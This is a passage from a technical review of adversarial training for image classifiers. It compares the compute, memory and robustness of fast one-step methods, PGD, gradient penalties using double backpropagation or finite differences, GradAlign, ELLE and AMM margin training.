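| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 | batch |
| FGSM, random start, N-FGSM, SORA | 2 | 2 | batch |
| Free training, m replays | m | m | batch |
| ATAS | 2 | 2 | batch plus dataset |
| GradAlign, ELLE | 3 | 2 | about 3 × batch |
| NuAT | 4 | 2 | about 3 × batch |
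| PGD-2 | 3 | 3 | batch |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 11 | batch |

ATAS sets a step size for each image from its gradients in earlier epochs. GradAlign and ELLE penalise bends in the loss surface, and NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs for clean and perturbed images. The table counts every pass equally, so it can't replace measurements of time and memory. In Teymourian and colleagues' tests on an RTX 4090, SORA was among the methods that used the least time and memory, while ELLE took about twice as long as SORA and used three times the memory. ATAS needed too much memory to run on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 larger images, on the same card.

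### Is a second attack step worth it?

PGD-2 takes 7 units, 40% more than a one-step method. The results below are averages over three runs with PreActResNet-18. Counting NuAT's passes in the same way as those of TRADES gives 9 units.

| Method | Units | PathMNIST clean | PathMNIST AutoAttack | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5 | 36.5% | 0.42% | 83.8% | 0.00% |
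| N-FGSM | 5 | 74.9% | 1.90% | 79.1% | 43.95% |
| SORA | 5 | 84.9% | 35.54% | 79.9% | 43.83% |
| NuAT | about 9 | 82.7% | 10.43% | 75.1% | 45.90% |
| PGD-2 | 7 | 83.5% | 40.84% | 83.8% | 42.30% |
| PGD-10 | 23 | 77.6% | 50.70% | 79.4% | 46.15% |

On PathMNIST, SORA was far more robust than N-FGSM, but PGD-2, which takes a second attack step, beat SORA by five points and lost little clean accuracy. PGD-2 also beat every one-step method on the other four architectures that Teymourian and colleagues tried on this dataset, leading SORA by 17 points on a small vision transformer.

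The ranking is different on CIFAR-10. PGD-2 is less robust there than N-FGSM and SORA, and only matches free training and FGSM with random start. But its clean accuracy is about four points higher than SORA's, which suggests that it trained on weaker perturbations. PGD-2 took two steps of 4 levels from a random start, so the average change was only about 6 levels, compared with 8 for N-FGSM. SORA used its maximum step almost throughout CIFAR-10 training, which also gives an average of 8, and as expected, it was about as robust as N-FGSM.

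Another SORA run supports this explanation. With the cap lowered to 12 levels, SORA's average change is about 6 levels, similar to PGD-2's. SORA then had 84.0% clean accuracy and 45.7% accuracy under PGD-10, compared with 83.8% and 46.9% for PGD-2. The second step therefore seems to help slightly on CIFAR-10 too when the perturbation size is the same. PGD-2 with larger steps might well match N-FGSM, but Teymourian and colleagues didn't test it.

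### The FastAT Benchmark

Comparing fast methods across papers is difficult because researchers use different networks, schedules and data. To remove these differences, Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty methods in one codebase. They trained every method for 100 epochs with the same optimiser and batch size, and without extra data, using ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and PreActResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet. They ran each method three times and reported accuracy under several attacks, training time and peak memory.

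These are some of the CIFAR-10 results:

| Method | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 7,027 s | 1.39 GB |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 2,937 s | 1.90 GB |
| LIET | 50.0% | 2,605 s | 1.40 GB |
| FGSM-UAP | 49.4% | 2,552 s | 1.40 GB |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.6% | 1,824 s | 1.95 GB |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 1,941 s | 1.39 GB |
| PGD without weight averaging | 44.3% | 6,954 s | 1.30 GB |
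| Free training | 44.3% | 1,979 s | 1.40 GB |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1% | 1,902 s | 1.39 GB |
| FGSM | 37.3% | 1,996 s | 1.39 GB |

LIET removes information about the label during training, FGSM-UAP starts the attack from a pattern that works on many images, and FGSM-RS-CS adds measures to make training converge more smoothly. The top five rows form the *Pareto frontier*, which means no other method in the benchmark is both faster and more robust than any of them.

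The best one-step methods come within half a point of PGD's robust accuracy in about 40% of its training time. LIET also stays close to PGD on harder datasets. It reached 26.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 26.9% for PGD with averaging, and 19.9% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 19.8%. NuAT fell to 14.4% on CIFAR-100 and 10.2% on Tiny-ImageNet.

Pan and Yao conclude that one-step methods can match or surpass PGD, but this depends on which PGD result you compare them with. Weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights and uses it as the final model, raised PGD from 44.3% to 50.5% and added about one minute to training. The one-step methods all use averaging, so the fair comparison is with PGD that also uses it.

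In the memory column, PGD with averaging and N-FGSM both peak at 1.39 GB, which confirms that longer attacks don't need more memory. Some fast methods need much more memory than PGD. On Tiny-ImageNet, FGSM-PGI used 18.6 GB, compared with 4.6 GB for PGD. FGSM-PGI starts its attacks from gradients saved earlier in training. Storing one perturbation for each of the 100,000 training images would take 4.9 GB, so several such arrays would explain the difference. GradAlign was the slowest one-step method on CIFAR-10, at 5,612 seconds, because its penalty contains an input gradient.

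The benchmark has two weaknesses. Pan and Yao helped to design LIET and FGSM-UAP, two of the five methods on the CIFAR-10 frontier, and they wrote the code for all the competing methods. An independent repeat would be welcome, though this isn't evidence of bias. They also test the checkpoint with the best held-out PGD-10 accuracy, which can hide a later collapse. Plain FGSM scores 37.3% in their table but 0.00% in the tests of Teymourian and colleagues. The choice of checkpoint probably explains much of that gap.

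Even the PGD-10 check can miss a model that isn't robust. ELLE averaged 50.7% under PGD-10 with a spread of 3.5 points, but its AutoAttack accuracy averaged 32.5% with a spread of 25 points. Two robust runs and one near 3% would give roughly those AutoAttack figures.

### When tuning costs more than PGD

A one-step method takes 5 units of compute per training step and PGD-10 takes 23, so five one-step runs use more compute than one PGD-10 run. In the FastAT Benchmark's measured times, four N-FGSM runs already take longer than one PGD run. Two one-step runs use more compute than one PGD-2 run.

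Teymourian and colleagues tried seven combinations of noise and step size for N-FGSM on PathMNIST. The best reached 37.1% accuracy under PGD-10, up from 18.8% with the recommended settings. The seven runs took as much compute as five PGD-2 runs, but a PGD-2 model with one fixed step size reached 47.5%. The improved settings also didn't transfer to CIFAR-10, where they cut N-FGSM's accuracy from 48.7% to 39.8%.

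Other methods did worse. None of five settings for GradAlign got above 9% on PathMNIST. AAER, which penalises examples whose loss falls during the attack, reached 32.6% at best, and six of its ten settings produced a network that gave every image the same label. Teymourian and colleagues argue that if people have to search this much for settings that work, they might as well use PGD.

SORA's main claimed advantage is that one group of settings works everywhere, but finding those settings took a search. Teymourian and colleagues tried 27 combinations on PathMNIST, using about as much compute as six PGD-10 training runs, and four of them ended below 30% accuracy under PGD-10. SORA's PathMNIST results therefore benefit from tuning on that dataset.

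The settings transferred to other datasets without further tuning. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA reached 18.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 17.2% for AAER and 15.5% for N-FGSM, although this was a single run. But Teymourian and colleagues' own tables also show N-FGSM beating SORA by 16.6% to 14.3% with WideResNet-28 on Tiny-ImageNet. All their results are consistent with the more modest claim that SORA avoids collapse.

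For a new dataset, PGD-2 is a sensible first run. It takes only 40% more compute than a one-step method, and it didn't collapse in any of the settings Teymourian and colleagues tried. One-step methods make more sense for training many models on similar data, because the compute spent finding good settings is then spread over all of them.

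## Budgeting for gradients of gradients

Every attack so far has used the input gradient as a fixed set of numbers. The code uses it to change the image, then discards it. Some defences instead include the input gradient in the training loss, so that training makes it smaller or more even. Updating the weights then requires computing how the input gradient changes with the weights, which is a gradient of a gradient.

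Computing gradients of gradients takes less arithmetic than its reputation suggests. A simple penalty on the input gradient takes 6 units per training step, one fewer than PGD-2. But it roughly doubles the memory needed for activations and tends to run slower than you would expect from the amount of arithmetic. Some defences also need several gradient-of-gradient calculations per step.

### A penalty on the input gradient

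Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. An attacker who can change every input value by up to ε can raise the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute values in g, so smaller slopes make attacks harder. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, made this precise. No perturbation of size ε can fool the network as long as

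$$\frac{\ell_0 - \ell(x) - \omega(\varepsilon)}{\lVert g\rVert} \ge \varepsilon$$

Here ℓ(x) is the loss on the clean image, ℓ₀ is a level below which the network is always correct, and ω(ε) is the most by which the loss can exceed its linear approximation within distance ε. When the perturbation limit applies to each input value separately, ‖g‖ is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. Small gradients help little if the loss is already close to ℓ₀ or curves sharply near the image.

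The simplest defence of this type adds a multiple of the squared norm of g to the loss. The derivative of that penalty with respect to the weights θ is

$$\nabla_\theta \lVert g\rVert_2^2 = 2\sum_i g_i\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta\,\partial x_i}$$

Each term contains a *mixed second derivative*, which measures how the slope for input value i changes when the weights change.

### One hidden unit by hand

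A simple example is a network with one input x, one hidden unit and two weights, w and v. Its output is v·s(wx), where s is softplus, a smooth activation function with s(z) = log(1 + eᶻ). We treat the output as the loss to keep the arithmetic short.

The input gradient is g = v·w·s′(z), with z = wx. If x = 0.5, w = 2 and v = 3, then z = 1, s′(z) = 0.731 and g = 4.39, so the penalty g² is 19.2.

The weight w affects g in two ways:

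- It multiplies the gradient directly, which contributes v·s′(z) = 2.19 to the derivative of g.
- It changes z, and with it the slope of the activation, which contributes v·w·x·s″(z) = 0.59.

Together they give 2.78, so the derivative of the penalty is 2 × 4.39 × 2.78 = 24.4. Gradient descent will therefore shrink w.

Most image networks use ReLU instead, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Its slope is 1 for any positive z, so s″ is zero and only the direct contribution remains, not the one through z. With the same numbers, g is 6 and the derivative of the penalty is 2 × 6 × 3 = 36. The penalty still works, and the software still has to differentiate the gradient.

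In *The Outer Product Structure of Neural Network Derivatives*, Bakker, Henry and Hodas (2018) wrote out the second derivatives of a ReLU network of any depth with respect to its weights and found the same pattern. Terms containing the activation's second derivative vanish, but terms linking weights in different layers remain, as do terms from the curvature of the cross-entropy loss.

ReLU does let the penalty miss nearby changes in slope. If z is slightly below zero, the unit is off and both g and the penalty are zero, even though a tiny change to x could switch the unit on and produce a slope of 6. The exact derivative doesn't show how close x is to that switch.

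### Double backpropagation

*Double backpropagation*, which Drucker and LeCun used in 1991 to improve accuracy on ordinary data, computes these derivatives automatically. During a forward pass, the software records every operation in a graph, together with the values it will need later. An ordinary backward pass walks through this graph once, and the software then deletes it. For a gradient penalty, the steps are:

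1. Run the network forward and record the graph.
2. Run backward to get g, and record these operations as well. In PyTorch, a widely used library, the programmer requests this with an option called create_graph.
3. Compute the penalty from g and add it to the ordinary loss.
4. Run backward from the total, through the recorded operations of both steps 1 and 2, to get the weight gradients.

In the hand calculation, the operations recorded in step 2 contribute 2.19, and following z back into the operations recorded in step 1 contributes 0.59.

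Training computes two products at each layer, Wa on the way forward and Wᵀg on the way back, and each takes 1 unit. Differentiating a product takes one new product for each of its two factors, so the final pass takes 2 units for the forward operations and 2 for the backward ones. The total is 6 units, twice the 3 that ordinary training takes. The ordinary loss uses the same passes, so it adds almost nothing.

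Activation memory roughly doubles, however deep the network is. The final pass needs every layer's activations and every gradient that step 2 passed between layers, and the two sets are about the same size. For the WideResNet-28-10 in the earlier estimate, activation memory rises from 2.3 GB to about 4.7 GB.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Robust Training of Neural Networks by Regularizing Adversarial Gradients*, describe the overhead of their gradient penalty as one extra backpropagation per step. The number of passes is correct, but the final pass goes through twice as many operations as an ordinary one.

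Their experiments also show that which gradient is penalised can matter more than how much computation the penalty takes. On CIFAR-10, with a small five-layer network and a budget of three levels, penalising the gradient of the cross-entropy loss left 2.1% accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack, a strong multi-step method. Penalising the gradient of the gap between the correct class's score and the best wrong score gave 48.2%, although both penalties need double backpropagation.

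### Hessian-vector products

The mixed second derivatives form a table with one row per weight and one column per input value. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights and one CIFAR-10 image, this table has about 34 billion entries and would take up 135 GB. The full *Hessian*, the table of all second derivatives, would also have an entry for every pair of weights and take up nearly 500 terabytes.

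Training never needs either table, because the penalty's derivative contains only the product of the table with one vector, g. To compute this *Hessian-vector product*, we hold a copy of g fixed, call it u, and take the gradient of the number u·∇ₓL with respect to the weights. Backpropagation finds the gradient of a single number with a small constant multiple of the work needed to compute that number, and each layer passes only one vector to the next.

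Bakker and colleagues show that the table of second derivatives, the Hessian, has a compact form for fully connected layers. With n layers and N weights, the Hessian for one example takes on the order of nN numbers instead of N². Convolutional layers don't have this structure, and averaging over a batch weakens it, so image defences rely on Hessian-vector products.

### Why PGD avoids this cost

PGD training needs many first derivatives but no second derivatives, because the weight update doesn't differentiate through the attack. Differentiating through it wouldn't change the result for the usual version of PGD, where each step uses only the sign of the gradient. A small change in the weights almost never flips a sign, so the derivative of the perturbation with respect to the weights is zero almost everywhere.

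SORA, the adaptive one-step method, also keeps computation low because it compares two input gradients only to choose a step size.

The table below applies the same counting to the methods in this section. A "set" contains one array per layer output for one batch.

| Training method | Units per step | Sets kept in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 1 |
| FGSM | 5 | 1 |
| Gradient penalty, double backpropagation | 6 | 2 |
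| Gradient penalty, finite differences | 7 | 2 |
| FGSM with ELLE | 14 | 3 to 4 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 15 | 4 to 5 |
| PGD-10 | 23 | 1 |

### Finite differences

A slope can also be estimated from two loss values a short distance apart. Finlay and Oberman use this to avoid double backpropagation:

1. Compute the input gradient g in the usual way.
2. Scale it to length 1 to get a direction d, and *detach* d, which means telling the software to treat it as a constant.
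3. Move the image a short distance h along d and compute the loss there.
4. Use the squared slope between the two points, ((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h)², as the penalty, and update the weights with an ordinary backward pass through both images.

In the one-unit network with h = 0.01, the estimated slope is 4.40 instead of 4.39, and the derivative of the penalty is 24.6 instead of 24.4. The calculation uses only first derivatives of the activation.

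Detaching d loses nothing here because d points along g, the direction of steepest ascent. Turning d slightly doesn't change the slope to first order, so its dependence on the weights doesn't contribute to the derivative.

The finite difference introduces an approximation error that depends on h. If h is too large, the loss may bend between the two points. Finlay and Oberman argue that this error is useful, because reducing the measured difference also discourages bends. If h is too small, rounding error dominates. The two losses in the example are 3.94 and 3.98. In half precision, a 16-bit number format that speeds up training, numbers of this size are about 0.002 apart, so rounding can shift the estimated slope by about 4%. With h = 0.001, the shift could reach 44%.

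In Finlay and Oberman's measurements, finite differences were about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks for MNIST and about 50% faster on networks for CIFAR-10, although by pass count they should be slightly slower, at 7 units compared with 6. This is probably because GPU libraries are heavily optimised for ordinary forward and backward passes and much less so for differentiating a backward pass. Double backpropagation also moves more data in and out of memory.

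Their CIFAR-10 results, with attacks on 1,000 test images, were as follows:

| Training | Hours | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.06 | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% |
| Finite-difference penalty | 5.15 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% |
| PGD-7, trained at 2/255 | 10.82 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% |
| PGD-7, trained at 8/255 | 12.10 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% |

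Training with the penalty took 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, close to the predicted 2.3. Training with PGD-7 took 5.3 to 5.9 times as long, compared with a predicted 5.7.

Finlay and Oberman report that the penalised model is about five points less robust than adversarially trained models. That is correct for the model trained at 2/255, but the one trained at 8/255 leads by almost 13 points when attacked at 8/255. The penalised model is also worse than the first PGD-7 model in all three accuracy columns. It needs only half the time, but the comparison leaves out PGD-2, which takes the same 7 units as the penalty.

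On ImageNet, the penalty raised training time on four GPUs from 20.3 hours to between 32.6 and 33.9 hours, an increase of 61 to 67%, somewhat above the 50% that Finlay and Oberman quote. With the stronger penalty, the network's top five guesses included the correct label for 47% of images at a perturbation budget of 2/255, but for only 4% at 8/255.

### Penalising curvature

*Curvature regularisation* (CURE), which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed in 2019, penalises the curvature of the loss surface instead of its slope. Curvature is a second derivative, so an exact penalty would need third derivatives for the weight update. CURE replaces the curvature with the difference between the input gradients at two nearby points. This removes one level of differentiation, but training still needs double backpropagation because the penalty contains gradients.

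ELLE and GradAlign are both meant to keep the loss surface close enough to linear for one-step training to work. ELLE does this using only loss values, so it avoids computing gradients of gradients.

### Stopping the gradient in the wrong place

The least compute-intensive way to avoid second derivatives is to detach part of the penalty, but it is easy to detach too much. If the code detaches g itself, the penalty becomes a constant, and its derivative in the one-unit network falls from 24.4 to zero. Training then runs at nearly normal speed and a penalty value still appears in the log, but the penalty has no effect on the weights. Comparing the weight gradients with and without the penalty on one batch reveals the mistake.

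Whether to detach a gradient is less clear-cut when a penalty compares two of them. Detaching one makes it a fixed target for the other and saves 4 units, but the optimiser then follows only part of the true derivative. Training for a larger margin involves a similar choice.

### Recomputing activations

*Checkpointing* reduces memory without changing the mathematics. The software stores only some of the activations and recomputes the others when the backward pass reaches them. Suppose a network has 16 equal layers in four blocks of four. The software keeps the input to each block and rebuilds one block at a time during the backward pass. It holds about 8 layers' worth of activations at once instead of 16.

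With checkpointing, an ordinary training step needs one more forward pass, so it takes 4 units of compute instead of 3, where one unit is a forward pass. A gradient penalty is harder to checkpoint because its final pass needs values from both the forward pass and the first backward pass. Recomputing both takes at least 2 more units, for a total of at least 8.

Checkpointing is worthwhile when a job doesn't fit in the card's memory, but it never saves time on a job that already fits. Processing the batch in two halves and adding up the weight gradients also halves activation memory. This needs no extra arithmetic, but layers that normalise over the batch will behave slightly differently.

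### GradAlign and ELLE

An FGSM step finds the worst perturbation if the input gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested how far this holds during FGSM training by measuring the cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. The similarity is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch when catastrophic overfitting set in.

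Their penalty, *GradAlign*, keeps the two gradients aligned:

$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\; \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)$$

where η is random noise within the budget. Because the penalty depends only on direction, a network can't satisfy it by shrinking all its gradients.

Both gradients need double backpropagation, which takes 6 units each. The FGSM attack can reuse the gradient at the clean image, so it adds no units. The weight update on the adversarial example takes another 3, for a total of 15. This is three times the 5 units of plain FGSM training, which matches the average slowdown Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured on a V100.

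*ELLE*, from Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, tests straightness without any input gradients in the penalty. It picks two random points x_a and x_b within the budget around an image and a third point x_c on the line between them, at a random fraction α of the way. If the loss is straight along that line, its value at x_c is the weighted average of the values at the two ends. The penalty is the squared error:

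$$\big(L(x_c) - (1-\alpha)L(x_a) - \alpha L(x_b)\big)^2$$

For the curve L(t) = t², with end points 1 and 3 and midpoint 2, the loss is 4 at the midpoint and averages 5 at the end points. The difference of −1 equals −α(1 − α)/2 times the second derivative with respect to α, where α is the fraction of the distance between the end points. At the midpoint α is 1/2, and the second derivative is 8. The penalty therefore measures curvature using three forward passes. It also detects ReLU kinks between the points, which exact second derivatives miss.

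A variant, ELLE-A, keeps the penalty off until the error is more than two standard deviations above its average so far. It then sets the penalty to full strength and lets it decay.

With a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and an A100 GPU, 30 epochs took 5.06 minutes with FGSM, 6.29 with ELLE or ELLE-A and 15.89 with GradAlign. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report these accuracies, averaged over three runs:

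| Method | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLE | 80.1% | 42.8% | 59.7% | 18.3% |
| ELLE-A | 79.8% | 44.3% | 59.2% | 18.0% |
| GradAlign | 80.5% | 44.7% | 44.4% | 17.5% |
| CURE | 77.7% | 43.6% | 52.5% | 18.3% |
| PGD-10 | 79.1% | 47.0% | 59.6% | 24.8% |

At 8/255, ELLE-A performs as well as GradAlign and takes 40% as long. At 16/255, GradAlign's clean accuracy varied by 15 points between runs, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues couldn't find GradAlign settings that matched ELLE-A at large perturbation budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, using their own settings for GradAlign, saw no collapse even at 32/255, so its results seem to depend heavily on tuning.

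ELLE's training time rose by only 24%, even though its three extra points take 3 units each and bring its total to 14, almost as many as GradAlign. The three points don't depend on each other, so a GPU can process them together, and a batch of 128 small images probably leaves much of an A100 idle. The passes of double backpropagation, by contrast, have to run one after another. ELLE's overhead was larger in the tests of Teymourian and colleagues, and most of its time advantage could disappear with larger images or networks that fill the GPU.

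Abad Rocamora and colleagues acknowledge that ELLE's main limitation is memory, because it needs three extra points per image where earlier methods need one. Teymourian and colleagues list a similar memory figure for GradAlign, but it probably leaves out the gradients that double backpropagation has to store. With those included, GradAlign stores four sets of values, which take more than 9 GB for the WideResNet-28-10 above. It stores five sets if the code processes the adversarial example in the same backward pass.

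Independent tests of ELLE's stability have given different results. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) found that ELLE-A prevented catastrophic overfitting in every setting tested, once the strength of its penalty was tuned. Differences in tuning, or between ELLE and ELLE-A, may explain why ELLE was unstable in the FastAT Benchmark.

GradAlign's second derivatives may also be unnecessary. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, aligned the network's output scores at the two points instead of the gradients. This halved the training time and gave better results than GradAlign. They then removed the alignment and found that adding noise to the images was enough to prevent the collapse.

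GradAlign's 15 units are also enough for PGD-6, which needs no penalty and no extra memory. PGD-10 was more than two points ahead of GradAlign at 8/255 and seven points ahead at 16/255, so PGD-6 is probably the better use of the same computation.

ELLE is more useful for preventing collapse in long training runs and at large perturbation budgets. In 200-epoch runs on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10, N-FGSM reached 41.9% accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255, compared with 39.4% for ELLE. At 16/255, ELLE led by 18.8% to 13.8%, and at 26/255, N-FGSM fell to zero while ELLE kept 14.3%.

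On ImageNet at 2/255, plain FGSM was about one point more robust than ELLE-A, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse there at 2/255 or 4/255. Running the PGD-10 check first and adding a penalty only if training collapses avoids unnecessary computation.

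## Training for a larger minimum margin

A gradient penalty lowers the slope of the loss at each image, which often moves the decision boundary further from the image. Some defences directly target this distance, called the margin. They use an attack to estimate each training image's margin, then adjust the weights to enlarge it.

The compute needed to train for a larger minimum margin depends on whether training has to differentiate through the attack. Adversarial Margin Maximization (AMM) does, and each epoch takes 6 to 14 times as long as in ordinary training and uses 2 to 4 times the memory. Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training avoids this and takes about 1.6 times the computation of PGD-10.

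### Why a network's margin has no formula

The margin of an image is the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the network's decision. Much of the work below uses Euclidean length (the L2 norm), which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. By this measure, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74.

For a linear classifier, the margin is easy to calculate. The classifier computes a score f(x) = w·x + b and uses its sign to choose the class, so the boundary is flat and the distance from x to the boundary is |f(x)|/‖w‖. If the score is 6 and the weight vector has length 3, the image is 2 units from the boundary. Support vector machines, a classical method, make the smallest distance in the training set as large as possible.

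A deep network's boundary is curved and folded, so this formula doesn't apply. Wu and Yu (2019) point out in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* that computing a deep network's input margin is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. The margin at the last layer is easy to compute because that layer is linear. But a large margin there doesn't guarantee a large one at the input, since the layers in between stretch some distances and shrink others.

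Ordinary training also does not produce large margins in practice. Guo and Zhang (2021), in *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning*, cite proofs that gradient descent on a linear network eventually reaches the largest possible minimum margin if the classes are separable. But the gap to that maximum shrinks only in proportion to 1/log(t) after t steps, so halving the gap left after a thousand steps would take about a million steps in total.

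Margin training therefore relies on attacks. The margin is the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the decision, so any successful attack gives an upper limit on it. A stronger attack may find a shorter perturbation.

### DeepFool's linear steps

DeepFool, an attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2016, repeatedly treats the network as linear. With two classes and a score f whose sign gives the decision, each step from the current point x is

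$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_2^2}\,\nabla f(x)$$

This step has length |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖, the linear margin formula with the gradient in place of the weights. If the network is linear, one step lands on the boundary. Otherwise, DeepFool recomputes the score and gradient at the new point and takes another step.

Consider a classifier with one input x, one weight w and the score f(x) = x² − w. With w = 2, the boundary is at √2, or about 1.414, so an input of 3 has a margin of 1.586. DeepFool approaches the boundary like this:

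| Step | Position | Score | Slope | Step length | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 7.000 | 6.000 | 1.167 | 1.167 |
| 2 | 1.833 | 1.361 | 3.667 | 0.371 | 1.538 |
| 3 | 1.462 | 0.138 | 2.924 | 0.047 | 1.585 |

The first step is 26% too short, but the total after three steps is almost exact.

With more than two classes, DeepFool computes a step towards each rival class, using the gap between the two classes' scores as f, and takes the shortest one. It stops when the decision changes or after u steps. The final perturbation is the sum of the steps taken, Δ = r⁽⁰⁾ + … + r⁽ᵘ⁻¹⁾.

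Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019), in *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks*, allow DeepFool up to six steps. They report that it usually needs one to three on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and three to six on ImageNet.

### Deep Defense and AMM

*Deep Defense*, which the same three researchers introduced in 2018, adds a penalty based on the length of the DeepFool perturbation to the ordinary loss. For a batch of n images, the penalty is

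$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_{\text{correct}} R\big(-c\,\lVert\Delta_k\rVert\big) + \sum_{\text{wrong}} R\big(d\,\lVert\Delta_k\rVert\big)\right]$$

where c and d are positive constants and R is an increasing function. For correctly classified images, a longer perturbation lowers the penalty, so training pushes the boundary away from them. For misclassified images, DeepFool aims at the correct class, and training shortens the perturbation to bring them closer to it.

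If R is linear, training keeps enlarging the margins of images that are already safe. AMM instead uses R(t) = eᵗ. With c = 2, a correctly classified image with a margin of 0.5 contributes 0.37 to the sum and one with a margin of 2 contributes 0.018, so training pushes 20 times as hard to enlarge the smaller margin.

AMM also adds a *MIN rule*. It penalises a correctly classified image only if its perturbation is both

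- the shortest in the batch among images of the same class;
- among the shortest 20% in the whole batch.

In a batch of 100 images from ten classes, at most ten correctly classified images therefore affect the penalty. Misclassified images always count.

The rule is a compromise between training speed and the theory behind AMM, which links error on new data to the smallest margin in the training set. Penalising only the image with that margin would give almost all the others a gradient of zero and make training very slow.

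Yan and colleagues tested these choices on MNIST, using a small network with two hidden layers of 800 units. Averaged over five runs, the results were:

| Penalty | Images counted | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.79% |
| Linear | All | 2.26% |
| Linear | MIN rule | 1.28% |
| Exponential | All | 0.94% |
| Exponential | MIN rule | 0.90% |

The MIN rule helps a lot with a linear penalty but hardly at all with an exponential one. The last two results differ by 0.04 points, only slightly more than the spread between runs.

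### Where the time and memory go

DeepFool's steps have to run one after another, as in PGD, but each one takes more computation. A PGD step needs one backward pass, whereas a DeepFool step needs a separate backward pass for every candidate class to find the nearest rival. CIFAR-10 has nine rival classes. ImageNet has 999, so a practical implementation has to consider only a few of the highest-scoring ones.

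Training must then compute how the length of the perturbation changes with the weights. Each step depends on the weights through its score, its gradient and its starting point, which earlier steps determined. Unlike PGD, AMM therefore has to keep the recorded forward and backward passes of every step until the weight update.

The MIN rule doesn't avoid this work, because the code can identify the shortest perturbations only after finding them all. If the network classifies every image in the batch of 100 correctly, the code computes and records perturbations for at least 90 images that will have no effect on the penalty.

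### An estimate against PGD-10

As before, one unit is the arithmetic of one forward pass on a batch. Assume that there are ten classes and that every image takes the same number of steps. Assume also that the code compares the nine rival classes without recording anything, then repeats only the chosen backward pass with recording switched on. Each DeepFool step then takes 15 units:

- 1 for the forward pass;
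- 9 for the backward passes that compare the classes;
- 1 for the recorded backward pass;
- 4 to differentiate the recorded operations during the weight update.

As with a gradient penalty, the ordinary loss adds almost nothing, and each step stores two sets of arrays. The memory figures below are for the WideResNet-28-10 used in the earlier estimates, with a batch size of 128.

| Training | Units | Multiple of ordinary training | Sets | Activation memory |
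|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 23 | 7.7 | 1 | 2.3 GB |
| AMM, 1 step | 15 | 5 | 2 | 4.7 GB |
| AMM, 2 steps | 30 | 10 | 4 | 9.4 GB |
| AMM, 3 steps | 45 | 15 | 6 | 14 GB |
| AMM, 6 steps | 90 | 30 | 12 | 28 GB |

Code that records all nine backward passes would do much worse, at about 30 units and ten sets per step.

Yan and colleagues report that AMM usually takes 6 to 14 times as long per epoch as ordinary training and uses two to four times the GPU memory, depending on the network. By this count, the extra time corresponds to one to three DeepFool steps, the number they say small datasets need. The memory figures fit one or two steps, but three are also possible because the weights and the libraries' working space don't grow with the number of steps, which lowers the overall ratio.

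The agreement is reassuring, but the estimate depends on how many classes are compared. By the pass count, PGD with roughly 8 to 20 steps would take 6 to 14 times as long as ordinary training. AMM therefore takes about as long as standard adversarial training, and its memory use is the bigger problem.

Finding the perturbations twice would reduce memory use. The code could first run DeepFool without recording, pick the images that count, and then repeat the attack with recording on only those images. If 15 of 100 images count and each needs three steps, the total would be about 36 units instead of 45, and activation memory would fall from six sets to about two.

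AMM also conflicts with *batch normalisation*, a common layer type that rescales each image's activations using statistics from the whole batch. These layers would make each image's perturbation depend on the other images in the batch. Yan and colleagues replaced them in some networks and froze them in others.

For large datasets, they recommend using AMM only to fine-tune a network that has already been trained normally. On ImageNet, they fine-tuned two ResNets for ten epochs each. At 6 to 14 times the usual time per epoch, each run would take as long as 60 to 140 ordinary epochs.

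### What the higher-order gradients add

A single linear step estimates the margin as the score gap divided by its slope. Training can enlarge this ratio by widening the gap or by reducing the slope, but reducing the slope requires a gradient of a gradient. If the code treats the slope as a constant, the training gradient accounts only for changes in the gap.

Treating the slope as constant can push the weights in a useless direction. Suppose the gap is 2 and the slope is 4, so the margin is 2/4 = 0.5. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles both the gap and the slope, so the margin stays at 0.5. But if the slope is held at 4, the margin appears to rise to 1.

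Yan and colleagues measured the effect on the same MNIST network:

| Training | Test error |
|---|---|
| Without the regulariser | 1.79% |
| AMM without higher-order gradients | 1.46% |
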